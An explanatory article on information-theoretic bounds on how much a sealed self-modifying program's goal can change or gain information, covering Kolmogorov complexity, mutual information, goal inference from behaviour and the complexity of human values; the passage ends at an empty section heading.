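# Information-theoretic limits on how goals can change under self-modification without outside input

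## Self-modifying systems and two ways to measure information

A self-modifying program is a computer program that can change its own instructions while it runs. Suppose one runs on a sealed computer with no network, keyboard or camera. Its memory contains a written goal, such as a rule that ranks temperature settings for a building, and the program uses that rule to select each action. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the goal. How could the goal have changed after a million rewrites?

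A system that modifies itself without outside input may keep its goal, lose it, or end up with a very different one. But barring a very lucky guess, the goal can't gain much information about something the starting program had no information about, such as the wishes of tenants nobody had described to the machine. Two mathematical theories define information precisely enough to prove statements of this kind. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a single object by the length of its shortest description, while Claude Shannon's information theory measures information in terms of probability distributions. The general theorems in both are decades old and well established. No accepted theorem is specifically about goals, so applying these theorems to goals requires short derivations, and the result depends on what counts as the goal.

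### Steps and closure

Write S_t for the state of the system after t self-modifications, meaning its complete program and memory, and S_0 for the starting state. A self-modification step is then

S_(t+1) = f(S_t).

The function f stays the same even if a program can rewrite anything, including its own procedure for rewriting. That procedure is stored in memory, so it is part of S_t. The function f is the fixed hardware, which runs the memory's current contents until a rewrite replaces them.

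The formal model in Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, has this shape. A Gödel machine is a program that replaces any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has found a proof that the replacement is useful by a formally specified measure of utility. However radical the replacement, the state always follows s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)), where Env is the state of the environment and F is hardwired. Take away the environment and the equation above is what remains. (Schmidhuber's t counts hardware cycles and the t here counts finished rewrites, so one step here bundles many of those cycles.)

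"Sealed" can mean several things:

- **No data input.** After the start, nothing enters that the machine does not compute from S_0. A downloaded file breaks this condition, and so does a reading from an outside clock.
- **No random source.** The machine has no access to physical randomness. A pseudorandom generator is fine, because it computes its output from a seed already in memory.
- **No exchange of energy.** No power comes in and no heat goes out.

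The limits on goals apply to systems closed to data, even if they take in energy, as any running computer does. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, defined the field as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control", and illustrated the distinction with a rabbit's ovum. The ovum has plenty of free energy, so some growth will happen, but the energy doesn't explain why it grows into a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish. Similarly, electrical power explains why the sealed program keeps changing, but not which goal it ends up with.

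A program that keeps appending coin tosses to its own memory becomes harder to describe by about one bit per toss, even with no data coming in. For this reason, *Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) exempts true randomness from its statement that closed systems cannot increase in complexity. If a system has a source of true randomness, the step becomes S_(t+1) = f(S_t, R_t), where R_t is a set of fresh random bits independent of everything outside the case.

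### Kolmogorov complexity

A string of 10,000 ones takes up the same space in memory as a binary record of 10,000 fair coin tosses. But a very short program can print the ones, using a loop that prints "1" and a counter set to 10,000. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, put the size of this program at about log 10,000 bits, or roughly 14, plus a fixed overhead for the loop. Almost certainly, no program that prints the coin tosses is much shorter than one that quotes the whole string.

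The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Few strings have short descriptions, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits and each prints at most one string. So among all strings of n bits, the fraction with complexity below n − k is less than 2^−k. For strings of 10,000 bits, fewer than one in a million has a complexity below 9,980.

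A string can look random and still have low K. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a fixed program can compute the first n digits of π for any n, so only n needs to be specified. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that this takes at most log n + 2 log log n bits plus a constant, where logarithms are to base 2 and the second term covers marking where the number ends. Leaving out the constant, that is about 21 bits for n = 10,000 and about 29 for n = 1,000,000.

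The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, itself written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP description of x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most roughly the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument holds with the two languages swapped. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory is inherently asymptotic, so statements about how K grows are meaningful, but "K(a) = b" for a single object means rather little.

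The choice of description language matters for goals because someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the designers' intended goal. In that language the goal has a complexity of a few bits, and the compiler contains its whole content. So one has to fix the language in advance, and a bound that holds "up to a constant" is informative only about quantities much larger than that constant.

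Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If x is y with every bit flipped, K(x|y) is a small constant. If x and y record separate series of 10,000 coin tosses, K(x|y) is almost certainly close to 10,000, because y doesn't help to produce x. For the sealed machine, the relevant quantity is K(S_(t+1)|S_t). A program for f turns the old state into the new one, so this quantity is at most the length of that program plus a constant. The bound holds however large the state has become, even if the rewrite changes every bit in memory.

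No program can compute K for arbitrary strings. The notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives a short proof, which its author, Shalizi, credits to Nohre. Suppose a program P returns K(x) for every x. We could then use P to build a program V that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first string z whose complexity is greater than the length of V. But V is now a program that prints z, so K(z) is at most the length of V. This contradicts the choice of z, so P cannot exist.

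We can still find upper bounds on K by running a file through a compressor such as gzip and counting the bits. Grünwald and Vitányi accept this as a usable approximation for most strings in many sets of interest, while Shalizi states that gzip cannot approximate K. They differ mostly in scope. A compressor may do well on typical text, but it finds almost nothing to remove in the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them, and nobody can tell in general whether a given file is a case like that. So nobody can audit a sealed machine by measuring K before and after it modifies itself. The inequalities still hold, because proving that K(x) is at most some number only requires a program of that length that outputs x, even if it isn't the shortest.

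### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Shannon's theory starts from probabilities. If a random variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy H(X) is the sum over all x of p(x) log(1/p(x)). This is, to within one bit, the average number of bits the best code needs to transmit an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

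Now let a fair coin choose the goal of the sealed machine. The designer tosses it and means to enter "18 degrees" for heads and "22 degrees" for tails, but one time in ten a slip of the finger enters the wrong one. Call the toss X and the setting in memory Y. Before anyone reads the memory, the uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.47 bits, since the setting matches the toss with probability 0.9. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information:

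I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so the toss carries as much information about the setting as the setting does about the toss.

Then the case closes and the rewriting begins. The data processing inequality states that for every function T,

I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

It also holds when T uses random bits, as long as they are independent of the toss. Self-modification cannot give the machine more than 0.53 bits about which temperature the designer meant, but it can easily leave the machine with less. If a rewrite miscopies the setting one time in ten, about 0.32 bits remain, and if it always sets 20 degrees, none remain.

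Grünwald and Vitányi explain this by noting that the formula for mutual information contains only probabilities. A deterministic function can rename the possible values one for one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or merge some of them, which never raises the mutual information. Renaming can still have drastic effects. If the machine swaps 18 and 22, all 0.53 bits remain, but the designer gets the wrong temperature nine times in ten.

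### Which measure applies when

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their content. Grünwald and Vitányi distinguish the two theories by pointing out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if both messages are as long as a book. The coin above would still have supplied 1 bit if it had been used to choose between two goals that were each a thousand pages long, though the Kolmogorov complexity of either document could be enormous. Kolmogorov considered probabilities suitable for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but found it unclear how they would apply to the information in a single novel.

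A particular sealed computer with a particular starting program is more like the novel. If S_0 is simply given, a distribution that puts all its weight on S_0 has zero entropy, and the data processing inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. For the inequality to be informative, one has to specify which other programs or goals the designers might have loaded, and with what probabilities. Sometimes that is natural, for example when many copies start from varied initial settings. Kolmogorov complexity needs no such assumption, but it involves the unknown constant and is uncomputable.

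On average the two measures nearly agree. For any computable distribution, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome is at least the entropy, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. There is also an algorithmic mutual information for single strings,

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

up to a constant, where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. It has its own version of the data processing inequality, which Leonid Levin was the first to prove. Applying a computable function g to x can raise the information about y by at most K(g) plus a constant. Shannon's inequality is exact; this one has some slack in it.

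Random bits change little here. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the probability of gaining d bits of information about y by randomized processing is of the order of 2^−d. A sealed machine that guesses at random might well gain three bits of information about the tenants' wishes, but its chance of gaining fifty is of the order of one in 10^15.

The same work notes that none of these quantities separates meaningful from meaningless information. Shalizi regards K as a poor measure of complexity in the everyday sense because it is highest for random strings. A memory full of coin tosses would have a higher K than any carefully designed goal of the same length.

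### From self-improving intelligence to goals

People first applied this mathematics to self-modifying machines in an argument about intelligence. In June 2008, Mahoney asked the SL4 mailing list, in *Is there a model for RSI?*, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, in which agents make themselves more intelligent without an external test or outside advice. His list of arguments against the idea began with the claim that a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own.

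Taken literally, that claim is false. Peter de Blanc replied with a machine that prints a copy of itself with only the model number increased by one. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first, and the parent of the earliest such descendant printed a machine more complex than itself. The increase is tiny, since the descendants differ only in a number. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, granted the point and gave the correct form, which is that the complexity of the output is at most the complexity of the function plus the complexity of the input plus a small constant. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, repeated the uncorrected version in a survey of obstacles to self-improvement,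 citing Mahoney's message.

It is doubtful that any of this limits intelligence, and both McCabe and Yudkowsky denied that it does. Goals are a separate question. Yampolskiy asks whether encoded goals must stay unchanged from one generation of a self-improving program to the next, and whether the process could run in an isolated system, but does not connect either question to the complexity argument. If some fixed program can read the goal at step t, U_t, off the state S_t, then U_t is the output of a computable function of S_t, and the corrected inequality applies directly: K(U_t) is at most K(S_t) plus the length of the reading program plus a constant. The inequality is a theorem, but the existence of a short reading program is an assumption about the machine, and it may be hard to justify for a system that nobody wrote by hand.

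## What counts as the goal content of a program

The heating computer stores its goal in a labelled part of memory, so a short program can read it, and the only remaining step is to choose a measure of how much information the goal contains. Many programs have no such label, and for them it is unclear whether "the goal" refers to one thing.

### Three measures on one machine

Suppose the sealed computer heats a building of 1,000 rooms, each of which can be 18 or 22 degrees. Its memory holds a list of 1,000 bits, one per room, where 1 means 22 degrees. A fixed rule ranks outcomes by how many rooms match the list. Each tenant has written the temperature they want on a card on their door. The reference goal U* applies the same rule to a list of the tenants' wishes. The wishes follow no pattern, so they are as hard to compress as 1,000 coin tosses.

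"Goal content" could mean at least three things here:

- Goal complexity, K(U), is the length of the shortest description of the goal, whatever the goal is.
- Goal information, I(S:U*), is the algorithmic mutual information between the state and the reference goal.
- Complexity given the world, K(U|W), is the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal when given W, a full description of the world outside the case, door cards included.

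The table compares four lists that might be in memory. It leaves out constants and assumes that nothing else in memory concerns the tenants.

| List in memory | Goal complexity | Goal information | Complexity given the world | Rooms as the tenants want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 degrees everywhere | small | about 0 | small | about 500 |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000 bits | about 0 | about 1,000 bits | about 500 |
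| The tenants' wishes | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | small | 1,000 |
| The opposite of every wish | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | small | 0 |

A random goal is as complex as the tenants' wishes but almost certainly carries no information about them. Each list takes about 1,000 bits to describe alone and the two together take about 2,000, so the mutual information is 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 0. If the goal is instead the opposite of every wish, the mutual information is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits, because flipping every bit adds almost nothing to the joint description. This goal therefore carries all the information about U* even though it gets every room wrong.

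Partial errors behave the same way. A list that matches the wishes in 900 rooms, with the errors in random places, carries about 530 bits of goal information, and so does a list that matches them in only 100. Goal information is zero when the list matches half the wishes, and it rises as the number of matches moves above or below that. Someone who knew that the list was either the wishes or their opposites would need only one more bit to learn which, but all the tenants are comfortable in one case and none are in the other. So a bound on goal information limits how closely a goal can track U*, whether by matching it or opposing it, but doesn't limit how bad the goal can be.

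Goal information is also measured over the whole state, and the ranking rule may use only part of that state. A machine whose goal is 22 degrees everywhere could hold a copy of every door card in a log file. It would have 1,000 bits of goal information, none of which affects the heating.

Complexity given the world is small for any goal that a short instruction can identify, such as "do what my makers want" or "match the cards". Whether such a goal also has a low K(U) depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome includes the cards as well as the temperatures, "match the cards" is a complete and very short ranking rule. If an outcome is only a set of temperatures, the rule must include the 1,000-bit list. A sealed machine with the short rule could not determine which temperatures to choose without reading the cards, which would require outside input.

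*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains goal complexity through Kolmogorov complexity, but grades agents partly by how they pursue goals, such as whether they can break a goal into subgoals. Description length doesn't measure how an agent pursues a goal, so "win at go" takes few bits to specify however hard it is to do.

### Why a program may have no unique goal

The heating computer has its list because someone wrote the program that way. Most formal theory also assumes that the goal is given explicitly. Game theory, for example, gives each player a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Oesterheld (2016) points out that brains are physical systems inside the world and that their preferences result from physical processes, which raises the question of what the utility function of such a system is. Formal models can also represent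 the goal in more than one way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one formalism in which the goal is a utility function, another in which it is a probability distribution over observations, and a formula that translates between them.

*Math for AI safety* warns against assuming that a trained system's goal is whatever training rewarded, and adds that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, the obvious evidence of a system's goal is its behaviour.

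Some of the ambiguity in behaviour is harmless. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choices. Some less obvious changes to rewards also leave the best policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, reports that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments removes the ambiguity up to a constant. But this requires assumptions about how the agent chooses.

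Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent is rational. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function has a planner that makes the pair compatible with π, since a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Observing more behaviour can't help identify R, because the argument already assumes the observer knows π completely.

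The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails to rule out three degenerate pairs:

- a reward function that is zero everywhere, with a planner that always returns π;
- a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward;
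- the negative of that reward, with a planner that greedily takes the lowest.

They argue that no compatible planner-reward pair can be much simpler than π itself, because applying the planner to the reward is a short operation that yields π. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of π and a short wrapper, so its complexity is within a constant of the minimum. Penalizing running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

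By the same reasoning, if (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, so is the pair with the negated goal, (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The second pair's description is longer only by the two negations. For example, a heating system that competently pursues its tenants' comfort behaves exactly like one that pursues their discomfort but gets every decision wrong.

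To show that Occam's razor actively favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair, the one people would judge reasonable, to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, mainly because it has to specify the size of every human bias. For instance, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, between people, and within one person over time.

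This is the weakest part of the argument, because human behaviour is very complex, so the intended pair can be very complex too and still be the shortest way to produce it. If the brain contains something close to the intended planner and reward, the shortest program for π might use them, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the intended pair yields a detailed account of biases, while the degenerate pairs yield trivial ones, so the intended pair must contain extra information unless some short program can compute the biases from π. Nobody has found such a program, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Even if the conjecture is false, the intended pair would be shorter than the degenerate pairs by at most the length of a wrapper or a double negation, and a change of programming language could reverse the order.

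Later work has found related gaps in narrower settings. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare options in pairs and whose choices depend on reward, attention and default tendencies. For any proposed reward values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly, so more comparisons or a Bayesian prior cannot by themselves recover the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well. If we assume only that the agent's average regret vanishes over time, we can generally infer from its behaviour only the preferred action in each state. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, which means choosing better actions with exponentially higher probability, we can bound the error in the inferred rewards, but the paper notes that this model doesn't account for the limits of human rationality.

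One can also look for the goal inside the program. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet. She might want to win money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she might want her opponent, Bob, to win because she hopes to seduce him, in which case it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. She calls either way, but the code seems to reveal which outcome she wants. This only works if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a neural network.

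### Defining a goal by description length

Several researchers accept that behaviour alone does not determine a system's goal, and define the goal by how well it compresses or predicts the behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of a system. A "device" description maps inputs to outputs directly, while an "agent" description gives a utility function that the outputs approximately maximize. In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent and the probability of each goal.

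A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws predict its path more simply than a desire to reach the ground does. Such a desire wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a go-playing program, counts as an agent because "it wants to win at the game of go" replaces an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights. Orseau and colleagues also allow for goals that change partway through by assigning a probability of 1/(t+1) to a switch at step t. An observer can then treat drift in a system's goals as a sequence of goals instead of concluding that the system has none.

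Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has a stricter definition. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes it as weighting utility functions by their Kolmogorov complexity. In one version, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if, for some utility function U and some set of beliefs about the environment, every policy that does at least as well as π has a complexity of at least K(U), plus the number of bits needed to specify the beliefs, plus g. The degenerate reward for "doing exactly what π does" fails this test because it takes about as many bits to specify as π itself, which leaves g near zero. The negated goal −U also fails, because if π does terribly by that standard, many very simple policies do better. Kosoy gets the sign of the goal right by assuming that programs are good at pursuing their goals, which is the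 kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

However, a very capable optimizer may itself have low complexity, because "search all the options and take the best one by U" is a short program. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of Kosoy's research programme, warns that some very agentic programs could score low on a related measure for this reason. One possible remedy is to count computing time and memory as well as length. *PreDCA*, an explainer of Kosoy's proposal for having an AI infer its users' goals, raises the worry that the inferred goal could be "act exactly like this brain". The suggested answer is again a simplicity prior.

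MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use prediction instead of description length. They measure how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's choices from a utility function. In their example, a mouse that walks towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure treats U and −U alike. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a sign could fix this. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure, with 0 for random performance, 1 for full use of the model's capabilities and negative values for anything worse than random.

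Inferring a program's goals from its behavior requires adjusting for capability, because a program can have a goal and still fail to achieve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language model agents on grids and found that the share of optimal moves fell as the agent got farther from its target. The decline probably reflects the difficulty of the task at longer distances rather than a weaker goal.

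Even when an agent acts optimally for one goal, a different goal can seem to fit its behaviour better. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid world and enlarged the region that counted as the goal. The policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so they also fitted a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares. This narrower goal gave stronger evidence of goal-directedness than the original goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make this kind of ambiguity their main objection. They give the example of a mouse that could want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and isn't an objective property. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar view, and observes that a rock can count as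 having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

For a closed system, this ambiguity is less damaging than it sounds. One can pick any computable procedure D for assigning goals to states and set U_t = D(S_t). It follows from the inequality for algorithmic information that

I(U_t:U*) ≤ I(S_t:U*) + K(D),

up to a constant. Different procedures will attribute different goals to the same machine, but the bound holds for each of them. The catch is K(D). A procedure that printed the tenants' wishes whatever the state would find the perfect goal in every machine, and all the information would come from D. A procedure that relies on detailed human judgements about what counts as rational is a milder case of the same thing, so the bound is informative only if D is short compared with U*. It also requires D to be computable, and a definition that depends on exact values of K, as Kosoy's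 does, may not be.

### How complex are human values?

How much a limit on gaining goal information matters depends on the size of U*, the designers' intended goal. If U* took only 50 bits to specify, the limit would hardly matter, since the designers could simply write the goal in. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, states that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and can't be summed up in a few simple rules. Its main illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc."

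Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, adds the condition that the AI has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", so everything it needs must be in place when its makers finish it. Such an AI is a closed system with respect to human values, and Yudkowsky argues that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. Yudkowsky's thesis builds on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

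Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three claims: human values consist of many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and losing a small part of them can destroy most of the value. To illustrate the first claim, he imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI might propose a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. When corrected, it might propose a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another correction, a person in a simulated world with simulated friends. Each correction supplies a fact that the earlier ones didn't imply.

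The argument that no simple principle can capture human values relies partly on counting, since most long strings have no short description. This is weak evidence because human values came from a physical process that might have a short description, not from picking a string at random. The failure of past attempts to reduce all value to pleasure or another single thing seems like better evidence.

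The claim about losing small parts doesn't follow from complexity. The tenants' wishes are as complex as a 1,000-bit list can be, yet a machine that gets 900 rooms right satisfies 90% of the tenants. Yudkowsky has in mind values whose parts depend on each other. For example, a description of a good life fails if it leaves out the requirement that someone be conscious to live it. Some human values are probably like that, and others are more like the tenants' wishes.

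Stating the thesis in terms of K also raises a problem. Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly simple program might pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories until one produced a species relatively similar to humans. If so, K(U*) is low. He answers that such a program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mistreat the minds it created, so the formal version of the thesis covers only viable and acceptable ways of building an AI. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the thesis a claim about description length under limits on computation, while the theorems for closed systems use plain K, which ignores running time.

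The thesis also depends on what counts as human values. LessWrong grants that perhaps only some of them are morally relevant, and that those might form a tractable subset. Yudkowsky adds that settling the question requires a well-specified metaethics, an account of what makes something valuable.

Another objection is that an AI could hold a short instruction to find out what people want. This is compatible with the thesis, whose condition rules out consulting people. But the instruction may be longer than it looks. The wishes in the example are written on cards, but human values are mostly not written down, and a program that extracted them from a description of people would have to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is right, that takes a lot of information beyond the behaviour itself. *Preferences as an (instinctive)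 stance*, a follow-up to their argument, adds that a model can predict people well without identifying their preferences. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that K(U*|W) is only a few bits for human values because "do what people want" is a short sentence.

Even when K(U*) is high, a closed system may already hold much of the information needed to specify U* if it was trained on a large body of human writing before outside input stopped. But the rule that ranks outcomes might not use any of that information, as with the copies of the door cards in the log file.

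## How much goal content a closed system can gain

Whatever information about U* a system holds when outside input stops, later rewriting can add very little to it. The obvious way to prove this is to bound a single rewrite and then add up the rewrites. A program for f turns S_t into S_(t+1), so

K(S_(t+1)) ≤ K(S_t) + K(f) + c.

The sum is too loose a bound to be useful. If K(f) and the constant total 500 bits, the bound after a billion rewrites is 500 billion bits, because the sum counts the same program f a billion times.

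### A bound on the whole state

A better proof describes the whole run at once. To print S_n, a program needs a description of S_0, the program for f, and the number n. It rebuilds S_0, applies f to it n times in a loop, and prints the result. Since f never changes, one copy of it is enough, and

K(S_n) ≤ K(S_0) + K(n) + c,

where c covers f and the loop. Only K(n) grows as the rewriting goes on. By the formula from Grünwald and Vitányi that gave the complexity of the digits of π, K(n) is at most about log n + 2 log log n. For a machine that rewrites itself a billion times a second, and leaving out the constant, this gives:

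| Running time | Rewrites | Largest possible rise in K |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 10^9 | 40 bits |
| One day | 8.6 × 10^13 | 57 bits |
| One year | 3.2 × 10^16 | 66 bits |
| The age of the universe | 4.4 × 10^26 | 101 bits |

The state's complexity doesn't have to rise steadily towards these limits. A round number such as 10^9 has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so the state after exactly a billion rewrites may be simpler than the state a few thousand rewrites earlier.

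For most n, no better general bound is possible, as de Blanc's machine shows. Each rewrite copies the machine and increases its model number by one, so the nth machine keeps everything the original contained and adds only the number of rewrites, n. A short program can recover both S_0 and n from the nth machine, so that machine's complexity is close to K(S_0) + K(n) unless n happens to be related to S_0.

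A cruder argument gives nearly the same result without any constants. A deterministic system passes through at most n + 1 states in n rewrites, including the first, so it has at most n + 1 goals. K(n) is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one state on this list.

### From the state to the goal

Let D be the procedure that assigns a goal to each state, so that U_n = D(S_n). Running D after the loop gives

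K(U_n) ≤ K(S_0) + K(n) + K(D) + c.

The first term on the right is the complexity of the whole starting state, which may be far larger than that of the starting goal. For example, the machine whose goal is 22 degrees everywhere also has a log file containing every tenant's door card. One rewrite can copy that file into the goal, raising goal complexity from a few bits to 1,000. The tighter bound K(U_n) ≤ K(U_0) + K(n) + c holds only if each new goal depends on nothing in memory except the previous goal, a condition that a system able to rewrite anything need not satisfy.

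The term K(D) matters because part of a state can be more complex than the whole. Suppose a building has only 30 rooms, and the machine fills its memory with every possible list of 30 bits, in order. The roughly one billion lists take up about 4 gigabytes, but a very short program can print them all. One of the lists matches the tenants' wishes exactly, whatever those wishes are. But specifying which one takes 30 bits, as many as writing out the wishes, so the machine has gained no information about the tenants.

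*Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about physics. If a program of a few hundred bits generated an entire universe, printing just the Earth would take a longer program, because it would also have to specify the Earth's location. The post also describes a program that simulates 10^44 competing organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived, and prints the one with the highest score. The winner is no more complex than the program, since "the highest scorer" is a short description that identifies it. Identifying an arbitrarily picked organism could take up to 146 bits.

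An ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory has 2^36 bits, so specifying a passage by the addresses of its first and last bits takes up to 72 bits, which is more than the machine could gain in a year of rewriting. If the machine stores a pointer to the passage it uses as its goal, that pointer is part of S_n and the bound already counts it. But if an observer searches the memory for something that looks like U* and concludes that the machine has acquired the right goal, those 72 bits may have come from the observer.

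### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

The logarithmic bound appeared in a model of self-improving programs in 2008. In September of that year, three months after asking the SL4 list for such a model, Mahoney announced a draft paper with a definition of recursive self-improvement and a "rather trivial" program that satisfied it. Yampolskiy sets out the definitions in the 2015 survey, and they appear again in Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*:

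- A goal is a function G that gives every natural number a score.
- P(t) is the number that program P outputs on input t if it halts within t steps, and 0 if it doesn't.
- P has goal G at time t if allowing more time never lowers the score and at some point raises it. In symbols, G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)) for every later t′, and for at least one of them the inequality is strict.
- Q improves on P if both have goal G and, roughly, Q gets higher scores in the same running time.
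- An improving sequence is an infinite series of programs P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, each of which improves on the one before.

Mahoney uses the special input −1 to mean "print your successor". P_1 is a recursively self-improving program if each P_i, given −1, prints P_(i+1), and the resulting sequence is improving. His main result is that the complexity of P_n grows no faster than a constant times log n. A loop that starts with P_1 and requests a successor n − 1 times produces P_n, so a description of P_n needs only P_1 and n.

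Yampolskiy concludes from this that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if "knowledge" means information that P_1 did not determine. The conclusion is too strong if "knowledge" also includes results that P_1 determined but had not yet computed, because K ignores running time.

This definition has two limitations as a model of goals. First, G stays fixed for the whole sequence, so a program whose goal changes along the way doesn't count as self-improving. Second, one program can have many goals, which is a simple case of the ambiguity in inferring goals from behaviour. For example, a program that prints its own input has every goal G that never falls and keeps rising, such as "the number itself" or "how many primes there are up to this number".

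Another member of the list soon objected more generally that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. Mahoney agreed that under his definitions a program that rewrites itself is no different from a simple program with a goal, meaning one whose output would improve with more time. He wrote that he had wanted to capture improvement that uses no external information beyond what was available at the start. The agents must already know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they are making progress. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution.

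The concession doesn't affect the logarithmic bound, because its proof doesn't assume that the programs improve. The bound holds for any sequence in which each program prints the next, even if each is worse than the last.

### Information about a fixed goal

A bound on K(U_n) treats all goals alike. To bound how much the system can learn about U* in particular, we can use Levin's version of the data processing inequality, by which applying a computable function g adds at most K(g) bits plus a constant. It is the first of two results from 1974 that Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, calls information conservation inequalities. Let g be the function that applies f exactly n times. The only part of g that depends on n is the number n itself, so K(g) is at most K(n) plus a constant, and

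I(S_n:U*) ≤ I(S_0:U*) + K(n) + c.

The version for goals is not a published theorem, but it follows from Levin's published inequality by this substitution alone. A billion rewrites can therefore add at most about 40 bits of goal information, plus the constant.

The reason is easiest to see through conditional complexity. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, describes it as "a kind of one-sided distance", because it obeys a triangle inequality. One way to get from x to z is to go from x to y and then from y to z, so K(z|x) is at most K(y|x) + K(z|y) plus a constant. For the sealed machine this becomes

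K(U*|S_0) ≤ K(S_n|S_0) + K(U*|S_n) + c.

The first term on the right is the distance from S_0 to S_n, which is at most K(n) plus a constant. If that distance is 40 bits, S_n can be at most about 40 bits closer to U* than S_0 is.

### How long the machine would have to wait

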